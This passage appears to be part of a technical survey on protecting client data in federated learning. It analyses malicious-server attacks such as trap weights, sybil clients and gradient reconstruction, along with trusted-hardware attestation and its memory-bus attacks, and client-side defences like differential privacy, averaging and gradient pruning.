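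To compute the next model, clients need the sum of the updates, which secure aggregation normally gives only to the server. Publishing the sum reveals little that clients don't already know. With plain gradient descent, anyone who has two successive models can subtract one from the other and divide by the step size to get the average gradient. But an operator that hides its weights from clients, as in the NOMAI system of Sun and colleagues, cannot publish the sums without giving clients information about the weights. It would have to publish commitments instead and prove in zero knowledge that it computed the step correctly.

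### Auditing an entire training run

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way to audit how a single developer trained a model. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier who has the data repeats the training for some of these intervals, usually those with the largest changes, and compares the results with the saved weights. Because hardware does not always give the same result twice, the verifier has to accept small differences.

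That tolerance lets a dishonest developer cheat. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that the developer can invent a series of saved weights and slightly alter the training data so that each interval appears to lead to the next. This takes less computation than real training. Fang and colleagues described further attacks in 2023.

Proof-of-learning does not transfer well to federated learning, because no verifier has all the clients' data. But clients can check the server without repeating one another's training, by checking only the sum of their updates and the optimizer's step. Both can be reproduced exactly if they are computed in integers, so they can require an exact match, which leaves no error tolerance for a malicious server to exploit.

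A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need to share the data, but it takes far more computation than a proof of the sum. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million weights and a batch of 16 images. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Korneev and Ramon found three federated learning systems that prove clients' local training this way for linear regression, a naive Bayes classifier (a simple statistical model) and a small neural network.

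### Steering the model with fake clients

A correct sum can still include updates that the server chose. If the server controls fake clients, known as sybil clients, it can have them sign and submit any numbers. The proof is still valid because the server adds these numbers correctly.

Suppose a weight is currently 1.0, and the server updates it by adding the average of the changes that five clients return. Four honest clients return 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.4. To set the weight to 3.0, the server needs an average change of 2, or a total of 10, so its fake client submits 9.6. One fake client can replace the whole model with trap weights by doing this for every weight.

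Making all clients commit to their updates before the server sees any of them helps only a little. The fake client then has to guess the honest clients' total. If it assumes zero and submits 10, the new weight is 3.08. The error is no larger than the change the round would have made without the fake client's contribution, but it could still spoil an attack that needs precise weights.

Wang and colleagues name fake clients as a threat, but their proof only excludes updates without a valid signature, and a fake client with registered keys can produce one. Guo states that even a maliciously secure protocol does not stop corrupt participants from choosing harmful inputs. According to Korneev and Ramon, almost all schemes for verifying the sum assume that clients follow the protocol. That assumption is reasonable for catching a careless server, but not when the server can create clients itself.

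### Can validity checks on updates close the gap?

Many systems reject updates that fail a validity test, most often a limit on their norm, or overall size. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that clients can prove they respect such a limit without revealing their updates. These tests normally protect an honest server from dishonest clients. Here the server benefits from letting bad updates through, so clients also need proof that it applied the test.

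A limit on update size prevents a sudden replacement of the model but still allows gradual steering. If k of n clients are fake and no update can be larger than C, the fake clients can move the model by at most kC/n per round. To move it a distance D, they need about Dn/(kC) rounds if the honest clients do not pull it back.

How much protection this gives depends on the attack. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, 3,072 inputs and weights with a standard deviation of 0.5, replacing all the weights with a new random set moves them a total distance of about 1,240. Multiplying the positive weights by 0.99, as in the mildest form of trap weights, moves them only about 6.2. With a limit of 1 and ten fake clients among 100, the replacement would take around 12,400 rounds, but the scaling only 62. Changes this slow would also look much like ordinary training to a client that compares each model with the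 last. Nobody seems to have tested whether such steering works against real training.

Tests that compare updates with one another can help a malicious server remove honest updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues measure how closely each update points in the same direction as the average, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction. One version of their method discards every update that scores below the mean score. Suppose three honest clients submit (1, 0) and five fake ones submit (0, 1). The average points in the direction (3, 5), so the honest updates score 0.51 and the fake ones 0.86. The mean score is 0.73, so the server discards all the honest updates and can prove that it followed the rule. The method assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious, but a server that selects the participants can easily violate this assumption.

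The strictest test would require each client to prove that its update came from real training. This would stop a fake client from submitting arbitrary numbers, but the client could still choose its training data. Boenisch and colleagues note that different batches can produce nearly identical gradients, so a fake client might find real examples that give roughly the gradient required for the attack. Clients could commit to their datasets before training starts, which would stop a fake client from picking new examples for each round. A fake client could still prepare a harmful dataset in advance, and nobody can prove from the numbers alone that a record describes a real patient.

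Validity checks therefore slow the server's manipulation of the weights, but how much it can change them depends on the number of fake clients. Ten hospitals that know one another can exclude fake members, and a real hospital that helped the server would risk legal liability and damage to its reputation. An app with millions of users needs someone other than the server's operator to control registration, and a public source of randomness to select the clients for each round. If 1% of registered phones were fake, a random group of 500 would contain about five of them. Under the same size limit as before, the fake phones would need about 620 rounds to scale the positive weights by 1%.

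## Running the server's code in attested hardware

Cryptographic proofs of the server's work are slow. A faster method is to run the server's program on a processor that signs a statement identifying the program. Clients then send their updates only to a program whose code they, or someone they trust, have approved. But they have to trust the processor's maker and anyone who can physically reach the machine.

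The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and prevents other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

### From source code to a signed report

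*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's design for processing data from phones in TEEs. Its method of identifying the server's program, called remote attestation, has these steps:

1. The developer publishes the program's source code.
2. Anyone can repeat the developer's reproducible build and get a file with the same hash.
3. When a TEE starts, the processor hashes the initial contents of its memory. This hash is the measurement.
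4. The program creates a pair of keys inside the TEE. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and ties the public key to it, using a signing key that the chip's maker has certified.
5. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the approved program.
6. If both are correct, the client encrypts its update with the public key from the report. Only the program in the TEE can decrypt it.

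The attestation report has to cover the public key as well as the program. Otherwise, the operator could forward a genuine report from the approved program along with its own key and decrypt the updates itself.

The measurement must also cover any software that could interfere with the program. In Google's design, the processor measures only a small piece of start-up software, which measures the next piece before running it, and so on up to the server's program. Eichner and colleagues say one expert could review all the start-up software. The faster of their two configurations also includes Linux, which is far too large for one person to review.

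If each client stored a single approved hash, every change to the server's program would require an update to the client's app. A transparency log avoids this. It is a public list where anyone can see new entries and nobody can remove one without being detected. The developer signs the hash of each new program and adds the signature to the log. Clients accept any program that has the developer's signature and proof of an entry in the log. Google uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit organisation, so outsiders can use the log, without examining any phones, to find every program that phones might accept.

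A program can be added to the log without anyone reviewing it. A dishonest operator could therefore log a harmful program and use it the same day, and outsiders would discover it only afterwards. Eichner and colleagues suggest that clients could also require an independent auditor's signature, but Google's production system did not do this when they wrote.

### Which parts of the server have to be inside

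Some systems put only the aggregation in a TEE. In *Papaya* (2021), a federated learning system from Meta, each client adds a random mask to its update and sends the result to the ordinary server. It also sends the seed for the mask, encrypted so that only an SGX enclave can read it. When enough clients have taken part, the enclave releases the sum of the masks, and the server subtracts this from the sum of the masked updates. This is efficient because only the short seeds enter the enclave.

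Attested hardware does not stop the server from sending manipulated weights. As with ordinary secure aggregation, the server can use them to suppress every client's gradient but one and read the remaining client's update from the sum, even though the enclave follows its published code exactly. Clients can verify the enclave's settings, such as the length of the updates and the minimum number of clients, but these do not include the model's weights. The server also computes the next model outside the enclave, so it can send any weights.

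To prevent this, the program in the TEE has to control three steps:

- **Initialization:** it generates the first weights from a joint seed, or compares a pretrained model with the agreed hash.
- **Aggregation:** it decrypts and adds the updates, applies the optimizer and keeps any values that the optimizer carries over between rounds.
- **Broadcast:** it signs the new weights together with the round number, and clients refuse to train on anything else.

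If the attested program signs the weights, the operator's ordinary machines can still deliver them, because any change would invalidate the signature. Without a signature, the operator can replace the weights on the way to the clients. But if the operator can supply the initial weights, it can include trap weights, and the program will train the model from them.

The program also needs to prevent the operator from restoring an earlier version of its state. Suppose three clients return updates of 5, 8 and 3, and the operator saves a copy of the TEE's encrypted state before the program adds them. The operator runs the program with all three updates and gets 16. It then restores the saved state, leaves out the first client and gets 11. The difference, 5, is the first client's update. The operator could also run two copies of the program at once, each producing properly signed models for a different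 group of clients.

A program that keeps its state only in the TEE's memory avoids this, but a crash destroys the state. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025), randomly chosen clients act as auditors and check that the program is continuing from the latest state. Each round produces a signed record that contains the hash of the previous record and names the next auditors. An auditor approves only one continuation of each record.

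Suppose there are 129 auditors, of whom 13 work for the server and will approve anything. If a round needs 80 approvals, two conflicting copies would each need 67 honest auditors, or 134 in total, but only 116 are honest. Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that about 129 auditors are enough when 10% of clients are corrupt and 10% drop out. The protection can fail if the random selection of auditors includes too many corrupt clients, but the chance of failure can be as small as one in 100 million.

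Their enclave also records a hash of each round's settings, including the current weights, so clients can confirm that they all have the same model. However, the server chooses those settings and updates the model outside the enclave, so it could send manipulated weights to everyone. Clients would then have to rely on the noise that the enclave adds to the sum.

### PPFL: training inside TEEs on both sides

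The research system *PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021) generates the weights and averages the updates in an SGX enclave on the server, and trains on phones in TrustZone, the trusted execution environment (TEE) on many Arm processors. Encrypted connections link the TEEs, so neither the server's operator nor the phones' owners can see a layer's weights or updates while it is being trained. Because phone TEEs have little memory, PPFL trains one layer at a time and releases each layer when it is finished.

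Mo and colleagues tried three known privacy attacks on models trained this way with CIFAR-10, including one that reconstructs images. None did better than guessing. But the attackers only observed the training. The researchers assume that the server's operator follows the protocol and that the TEEs can already identify each other securely. In the prototype, they put the encryption keys into the TEEs by hand.

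PPFL could probably resist manipulated weights better than a system that protects only aggregation, but clients would have to verify the server's program, and the enclave would need protection against being restored to an earlier state. When training starts from a public model, the server also chooses the early layers, which stay frozen outside the TEE, so clients would have to check those layers against an agreed hash.

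### Google's confidential federated computations

In Google's design, a TEE-hosted service called the ledger holds the keys that decrypt the data phones upload. Each upload comes with an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data and how often. Before uploading, a phone checks that the ledger's program and the access policy are approved. The ledger later gives a key only to a TEE running a program that the policy allows. Phones can therefore upload data before the program runs and don't have to stay online.

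Eichner and colleagues describe two ways to train a model with this system. In one, phones compute updates as usual and a TEE combines them. The software that starts each round and gives phones their tasks runs outside the TEE. The phones check the program that combines the updates but not the weights they receive, so a dishonest operator could still manipulate the weights.

In the other approach, phones upload encrypted training examples, and TEEs on the server do all the training. Google adopted it for Gboard, its Android keyboard, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026). A public log contains the access policy, which includes the complete Python training program and the hashes of the software that runs it. Individual gradients never leave the TEEs, so the operator sees only the series of noisy models that the program releases.

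The ledger also limits which saved states a program can restart from. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and its machine fails in round 206, the program can restart only from a state saved after rounds 200 to 205. Restarting from an earlier round would release the model for round 200 a second time with different noise, and the operator could average the two versions to remove some of the noise.

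Earlier deployments computed only statistics. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes one that found frequently typed words missing from Gboard's dictionary, including 3,600 Indonesian words in two days. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a similar system for studying how people use the Recorder app on Pixel phones. Meta's *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) uses SGX enclaves to compute statistics.

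| System | Purpose | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| *Papaya* | Model training | Enclave code and a log of its versions |
| *PPFL* | Model training (prototype) | Source code |
| *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* | Statistics | Enclave code and its hash |
| Gboard's new words (Van Overveldt and Ramage) | Statistics | Source code, with signatures for programs and policies in Rekor |
| Recorder (Google Research) | Statistics | Source code |
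| Gboard's language models (Daly and colleagues) | Model training | Training program, access policy and TEE software, but not parameters loaded later |

The entry for *Papaya* reflects its published design. Eichner and colleagues say the system does not let outsiders verify what it does. In the published design, the server also gives clients and auditors the log's latest state, so it could show them different versions unless they compared what they received.

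### Time, memory and model size

Most of PPFL's overhead comes from training inside the phones' TEEs. Mo and colleagues measured up to 15% more processor time, 18% more memory and 21% more energy on a development board with a phone-like processor. Training every layer took about three times as long as ordinary training, or longer. With a batch size of one, one round over all the layers of LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, took 108 minutes instead of 45. The server's averaging time rose from 0.06 to 1.9 seconds, which is negligible by comparison.

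The board's TEE had 16 megabytes of memory, enough for about four million weights with nothing else stored. ResNet-18 has three times as many weights, but PPFL only has to fit one layer at a time. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) accepts that PPFL protects privacy but objects to its constant use of TEEs. Clients worried only about manipulated weights could avoid this overhead, because they need a TEE on the server but not on the phone.

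On servers, the processor spends extra time encrypting memory and copying data into the TEE. Eichner and colleagues found that this slowed programs that move a lot of data much more than those that mostly calculate, but they give no figures. Adding updates involves a lot of data and little calculation, so it falls in the slower group.

Google trained its new English model for Gboard in three weeks, while the previous one took two months. The old system had to wait for phones to be charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so this comparison does not show that TEEs are fast. For a Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in six days, while the old one had used data from 8.5 million phones in 38 days. Daly and colleagues have trained models with up to 10 million parameters, using as few as 14 machines. They expect much larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEE.

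Larger models already run in TEEs for other purposes. According to Google's slides for a USENIX conference, its statistics systems run a language model with four billion parameters on ordinary processors. Speed and memory make models above 20 billion parameters difficult to run. These systems use the model to analyse text, which takes much less computation than training it.

### Attacks on the memory bus

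The operator of a federated learning server often owns the machine or can pay someone with access to it. In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. The attacks exploit the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value, which lets an observer learn to recognise some values without the key.

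Intel (2025) describes WireTap, which uses this pattern to decode memory, and Battering RAM, which redirects memory addresses so the attacker can read and change protected data. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extends WireTap's method to DDR5, the newer type of server memory.

| Attack | Hardware | Result | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Extracted secrets, including attestation keys | not given |
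| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Read and altered protected memory | under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Forged Intel attestations; extracted a program's signing key on AMD | under $1,000 |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. They say maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affects all DDR4 systems that rely on these protections.

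TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for federated learning. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine that passed every check as fully up to date, then used it to sign reports for programs that had no protection. A dishonest operator could do the same for an altered server program. The reports would name the approved program, so clients would send the altered one their updates. On AMD hardware, the researchers took a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. A service like Google's ledger also keeps its keys in the memory of such a machine.

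Neither manufacturer treated the attacks as flaws to be fixed. In its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. It had earlier pointed out that an optional integrity check on its newer processors gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD also planned no fixes, according to *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), published the day Battering RAM was disclosed, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail. However, AMD has released a patch against at least one other physical attack that it considered out of scope, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

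Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what this technology should protect against. The manufacturers' documents promised less than that, but the objection is fair when applied to services that tell users they need not trust the operator. Eichner and colleagues say they excluded physical attacks because these require great sophistication and have no known remedy. The first reason is now much weaker, because the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

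Some attacks need no physical access. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how the software that manages virtual machines could undermine SEV-SNP by changing a system setting. An operator can also watch which parts of memory a program uses and how long each step takes. Google's first version had no specific defences against this in its own programs.

In Google's approach to training, the phones upload their examples instead of updates, so anyone who breaks the TEE gets the data directly and doesn't need to manipulate any weights. Deleting the keys after a fixed period limits how much an attacker can obtain. Eichner and colleagues also suggest combining TEEs with cryptographic protocols, so that a broken TEE would not expose everything. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) presents a system that combines TEEs with secure aggregation, but it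 computes only statistics.

### Who still has to be trusted

Clients can reduce the risk of physical attacks by choosing where the server runs. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE services now check whether a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors. Intel notes that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls. Ten hospitals, for example, could rent a server from a cloud company with no stake in the project and reject attestation reports from any other machine. The project's operator could then attack the hardware only with help from someone at the cloud company. This offers little protection when the operator also owns the data centre.

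The manufacturer must still be trusted, because it certifies the keys that sign the reports. A manufacturer that misused its keys, or a government that obtained them, could vouch for a false program. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy fails only if the hardware's protections break and someone elsewhere in the system exploits the break. This helps an honest operator worried about intruders or rogue employees, most of whom cannot open the machines. It is less reassuring if the operator is dishonest and has the machines in its own building.

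Clients also depend on the people who review the code and on the app that performs the checks, which the operator may have written. Reviewers have to check what the published code does as well as whether it matches the measurement, because a program that passes each client's update straight to the operator would still produce a valid attestation report.

Harmful behaviour can also come from data that the program loads after attestation. In Google's design, the operator can supply the initial weights at this stage. They do not appear in the public log, so reviewers can see that the program loads weights but cannot inspect them. If such a program released its exact model after one step, the operator could load trap weights, subtract them from the result and get the average gradient. To defend against this, Google has the program limit each phone's influence and add noise before it releases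 anything. Reviewers can check this in the code whatever weights the operator loads, and the protection holds even if every other client is fake.

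## Limiting what a client's update can reveal

A client can also protect itself without examining the weights by limiting what its update reveals. It can add noise to the update, average over more data, or alter its training data or gradient. Of these defences, only noise comes with a guarantee that holds whatever weights the server sends, but enough noise for a strong guarantee makes the model less accurate.

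### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the distribution of an output. A procedure A provides it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set R of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

If ε and δ are small, the output looks much the same whether or not the client used the record, so nobody can reconstruct the record from it. Apart from the small allowance δ, the record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 3,000 when ε is 8.

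To apply this to a gradient g, the client first clips it, which means scaling it down if its norm exceeds a limit c:

g → g / max(1, ‖g‖/c)

The client then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to every number. Clipping each example's gradient separately protects single records, while clipping the whole update protects everything the client contributes in that round.

Clipping alone does not stop the server from recovering data. In the example from the first section, neuron A had a weight gradient of (0.05, 0.20) and a bias gradient of 0.25. If clipping halves these to (0.025, 0.10) and 0.125, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient still gives the record, (0.2, 0.8). If the client then adds noise of 0.03 and −0.02 to the weight gradient and 0.05 to the bias gradient, the division gives about (0.31, 0.46), which is far from the record.

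Clipping is still necessary, because otherwise the server could choose weights that make the gradients so large that the noise hardly matters. With clipping, the guarantee depends on the noise and the number of rounds, but not on the weights. Suppose a particular record is equally likely to be in the batch or not, and the server tries to guess which. If the client clips each example's gradient and adds noise to their sum, the server guesses correctly with probability at most Φ(1/(2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 1 this is 69%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

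The protection weakens if the client uses the same record repeatedly. The server can combine the updates from T rounds, which has the same effect as dividing σ by √T. After 100 rounds with σ = 1, the server could almost always tell whether the client had used the record. Clients therefore need to limit how often they use each record, or add more noise from the start.

### Who adds the noise

If the server adds the noise, it can read the clients' updates first or leave the noise out. Server-added noise therefore protects clients from people who see only the finished model, but not from a malicious server. An attested program that the operator cannot alter, like the one Google uses for Gboard, avoids this problem as long as the hardware is secure.

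In local differential privacy, each client adds all the noise itself and does not have to trust anyone else. In distributed differential privacy, each of M clients adds only a share of the noise, with a variance of σ²c²/(M − 1), and secure aggregation hides the individual updates. With 101 clients, each adds 1/100 of the target variance, so any 100 of them together provide the full target variance.

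The table compares the three arrangements for 101 clients, with standard deviations as multiples of σc. The last column assumes that σ = 1 and that the other 100 clients are sybils.

| Who adds the noise | Noise from each client | Noise in the sum if all are honest | Noise protecting the victim from sybils | Server's best guess about a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 0 | 1 | 0 | always right |
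| Each client, in full | 1 | 10 | 1 | right 69% of the time |
| All clients, in shares | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | almost always right |

If the sybils add no noise, the remaining noise has 1/100 of the intended variance, and so a tenth of the intended standard deviation. In the example with neuron A, the noise shrinks to 0.003, −0.002 and 0.005. Division then gives about (0.22, 0.75), which is close to the true record.

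### How fake clients remove the noise

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, carried out this attack on distributed noise with secure aggregation. The server selects one real client, sends it trap weights, and fills the rest of the round with sybils that return zeros. The sum is therefore the real client's update with only its own small share of noise. Sybils are a realistic threat, since Google researchers placed 189 of them in Gboard's real training system for a study.

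The server needs sybils for this because model inconsistency alone would leave the other clients' noise in the sum. Requiring every client to prove that it added noise would not stop the sybils, because the server knows their noise and can subtract it.

The server can also reduce the remaining noise by averaging. With trap weights and batches of 100, some examples were the only ones in their batch to activate certain neurons, up to 70 of the 1,000, which gave the server up to 70 noisy copies of each. Averaging 70 equally noisy copies would reduce the noise about eightfold. The server does not know which copies belong together, so it discards the noisiest, groups the rest by similarity and averages each group. Boenisch and colleagues recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 photographs this way. For film reviews, they matched each noisy word vector to the nearest word and often recovered the original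 text.

Clipping also has a weakness, because it limits the norm of a whole layer rather than of each neuron. The server can add an output class that never occurs in the data and connect it strongly to only 100 of the 1,000 neurons. Those 100 get large gradients and the rest get small ones, so the layer's norm can stay below the limit, in which case the client clips nothing. The copies from those 100 neurons are then much clearer. A client that compares the architecture with a specification would notice the extra class.

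None of these methods can reveal more than differential privacy allows. They work because a single client's share of the noise gives only weak protection. The main image experiments also used little noise overall (σ = 0.1, with 100 clients). Even the full amount would let a server tell almost every time whether a record was present, so the experiments do not show that a client would be exposed if it added strong noise itself.

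Other honest clients help protect the victim mainly by mixing their data with the victim's. In rounds of 50 clients with 20 examples each, the server could isolate 87% of the victim's examples when all the other clients were sybils (the paper's text gives 95%). This fell to 63% with five honest clients including the victim, 25% with 20, and zero with 40.

Clients can plan for some sybils by adding larger shares of the noise. If they assume that at least 25 of 101 clients are honest, each can add noise with 1/25 of the target variance. The total noise then has about twice the intended standard deviation when everyone is honest, but the victim's update still gets enough noise with up to 76 sybils. Participants could also use a cryptographic protocol to generate the full noise jointly, so that none of them knows it. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues knew of no such protocol for gradients and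 expected one to be impractical because gradients contain so many numbers.

### The cost in accuracy

Local noise protects clients best but damages the model most. With M clients, the noise in the sum is about √M times as large as with distributed noise, or about ten times as large in the example with 101 clients.

The total noise also grows with the number of weights, because the client adds noise to each one. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights, so with σ = 1 the noise has a norm of roughly 3,500c, while clipping limits the update to c. Much of this noise cancels over many clients and rounds because it points in random directions, so a project with millions of phones can tolerate far more local noise than one with ten hospitals. Training fewer weights, as in low-rank adaptation, also helps. With 120,000 weights, the norm of the noise falls to about 350c.

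Boenisch and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models became less accurate as more noise was added during training. They recommend local noise to users who do not trust the server, but expect few operators to adopt it because of the lost accuracy. Ten hospitals that know one another can exclude sybils and use distributed noise, which is a better option.

Garov and colleagues considered differential privacy insufficient against SEER. The privacy guarantee still holds for SEER's weights, as it does for any others. The likely problem is that noise small enough to keep the model useful is too small to hide an image.

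### Averaging over more data

Clients can reduce the leak without adding noise by computing each update from more examples, because more of them then overlap in each neuron's gradient. In the original trap-weight tests by Boenisch and colleagues, averaging over five batches of 100 MNIST examples cut recovery from 54% to about 12%, and averaging over 20 batches cut it to 2%. With batches of 20 examples, however, averaging over 20 batches still left 25% of the examples recoverable.

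Better attacks recover more from large batches. Nowak, Bott and colleagues (2024), in *QBI*, calculated how much a server can expect to recover if it relies on neurons that respond to a single example. The best it can do is to make each of N neurons respond to any given example with probability 1/B, where B is the number of examples. If the neurons respond independently, the expected share is

R = 1 − [1 − (1/B)(1 − 1/B)^(B−1)]^N

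With 1,000 neurons, this limit is 97.5% for 100 examples and about 17% for 2,000. Trap weights fell far below it on MNIST, so the drop to 2% is partly because the attack is weak. The attack by Nowak and colleagues, which draws ordinary random weights and changes only the biases, recovered 65% of ImageNet batches of 100 and 43% of batches of 200, compared with 46% and 29% for trap weights.

The limit does not apply to attacks that subtract one neuron's gradients from another's, such as the imprint module. Large batches also did little to stop SEER. Garov and colleagues used it to recover an image from 88% of CIFAR-10 batches of 512, and from 52% when the 512 images came from eight clients using secure aggregation.

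A client should average its update over its own data where possible. The server can use sybils or model inconsistency to undo averaging across clients, but not to separate the batches within one client's update. Averaging gives little protection to a client with little data, such as a phone with 30 photographs.

### When local training steps help

Boenisch and colleagues found that the leak did not diminish after five passes over the local data in FedAvg, while Wang and Li argue that local training defeats learned manipulation. These claims concern different networks and attacks, so they do not necessarily conflict about whether local training protects clients.

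Boenisch and colleagues obtained their result with trap weights in a fully connected network. If only one example x activates a neuron, each local step changes the neuron's bias by some number and its weights by that number times x. Suppose x = (0.2, 0.8) and the bias changes by 0.5 in the first step and 0.3 in the second. The total change is 0.8 for the bias and (0.16, 0.64) for the weights, and dividing the weight change by the bias change still gives x. This works as long as no other example in the client's local data activates the neuron during training.

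The amount of local data matters more than the number of steps. After one pass on CIFAR-10, the server recovered 58% of the examples from clients with 50 examples, 47% from those with 100 and 21% from those with 200. Five passes raised each figure by about four to six percentage points.

Local training did help in the same paper's convolutional networks, but only gradually for small photographs. The average error of the recovered CIFAR-10 images was negligible after one pass, 0.07 after three and 0.92 after five. This protection depends on the attack, and LOKI, an attack that adds its own layers, recovered most images under FedAvg.

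Wang and Li discuss SEER in convolutional networks. They reason that local steps train the model for the client's task and so overwrite what the server trained it to do, but their evidence comes from FedSGD. Local training offers no reliable protection in fully connected networks. Its protection against SEER is plausible but untested.

### Adding altered copies of each image

*OASIS* (Jeter, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence for image data in which the client adds rotated, sheared (slanted) or mirrored copies of each image to its batch, with the same label. If the copies activate exactly the same neurons as the original, the server can recover only a blend of the original and its copies. An earlier defence replaced each image with an altered version, which is not enough because the server then recovers the altered version.

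The researchers measured the quality of recovered images by peak signal-to-noise ratio. Against the imprint module with batches of eight, adding copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees reduced the ratio from 130–145 decibels, which is practically perfect, to 15–20, which made the images unrecognisable. Mirrored copies worked less well because the original often remained visible in the blend. Against trap weights, rotation alone still let the server recover many images perfectly from batches of eight. Combining rotation with shearing reduced the ratio from above 125 decibels to below 25.

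| Copies added | Accuracy on ten ImageNet classes | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 75.2% |
| Rotated | 92.6% | 74.3% |
| Sheared | 95.4% | 73.7% |
| Rotated and sheared | 90.9% | 74.6% |

The loss of accuracy is modest, but training takes longer because adding three rotated and three sheared copies of each image makes the batch seven times as large.

Jeter and colleagues did not test the defence against a server that knew about it, and such a server could probably get around it. They expect the copies to activate the same neurons because networks trained on altered images learn to treat them alike, but here the server chooses the weights. Rotation works against the standard imprint module because it leaves an image's average brightness unchanged. Suppose an image's top half has a brightness of 0.9 and its bottom half 0.1. If the server instead measures the difference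 between the two halves, the original scores 0.8, the two quarter turns score 0 and the half turn scores −0.8. The server can then separate the original from its copies by setting cut-offs between these values.

The server might also be able to undo a blend. Suppose a blend y consists of 40% of the original and 20% of each of the three rotated copies. The server rotates y in the same three ways and adds the results to y, which gives the sum S of the original and its copies. The original is then 5y − S. In practice, the server would have to guess the shares, and it could not recover the original this way if the shares were all equal. Jeter and colleagues argue that the server does not know the exact alterations, such as the amount of shearing. Clients could make guessing harder by choosing the alterations at random, but that would not stop the server from separating the copies with different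 cut-offs.

### Removing parts of the gradient

Gradient pruning sets some of the gradient's numbers, usually the smallest, to zero before the client sends it. Its effectiveness varies widely with the attack. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) reports that pruning more than 60% of the gradient hid all important details from one attack on CIFAR-10. However, the model's accuracy fell from 78% with half the gradient pruned to 62% with 80% pruned. The attack in *GI-SMN* (2024) still worked well with 90% pruned.

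Neither study tested manipulated weights, but pruning the smallest gradient values is unlikely to stop trap weights. When a neuron isolates one image, its largest gradient values correspond to the brightest pixels, which the server can still recover exactly. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) notes that pruning adds no randomness, so accurate reconstruction remains possible in theory if the number of gradient values left exceeds the number of values in the input.

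Nowak and colleagues designed a more selective method, activation-based greedy gradient pruning, which targets the neurons most likely to expose an example. The client counts how many examples in the batch activate each neuron in a vulnerable linear layer. If the count a is between 1 and 15, the client selects the largest values in that neuron's weight gradient, up to a share of

p = 0.01 + 0.94 × (a − 1)² / 14²

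The client then keeps a random quarter of the selected values and sets the rest of the neuron's weight gradient to zero. A neuron that responds to one example keeps 0.25% of its values, or about eight of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. A neuron that responds to eight examples keeps about 6%. The client does not change the gradients of neurons that respond to 16 or more examples, because an average of that many images reveals little about any one of them.

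This pruning reduced the share of perfectly recovered examples to zero, for the researchers' own attack and for the leak from honest weights. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it had no significant effect on an honest model's accuracy. Unlike skipping a suspicious round, pruning lets the client contribute the rest of its update.

Nowak and colleagues did not test a server that adapted to the pruning either. The imprint module would evade much of the pruning unchanged, because it compares neurons that respond to many images. Suppose each image in a client's batch of 64 falls between its own pair of cut-offs. The client keeps every neuron that responds to at least 16 images, so the server can still subtract neighbouring neurons' gradients and recover 48 of the 64 images exactly.
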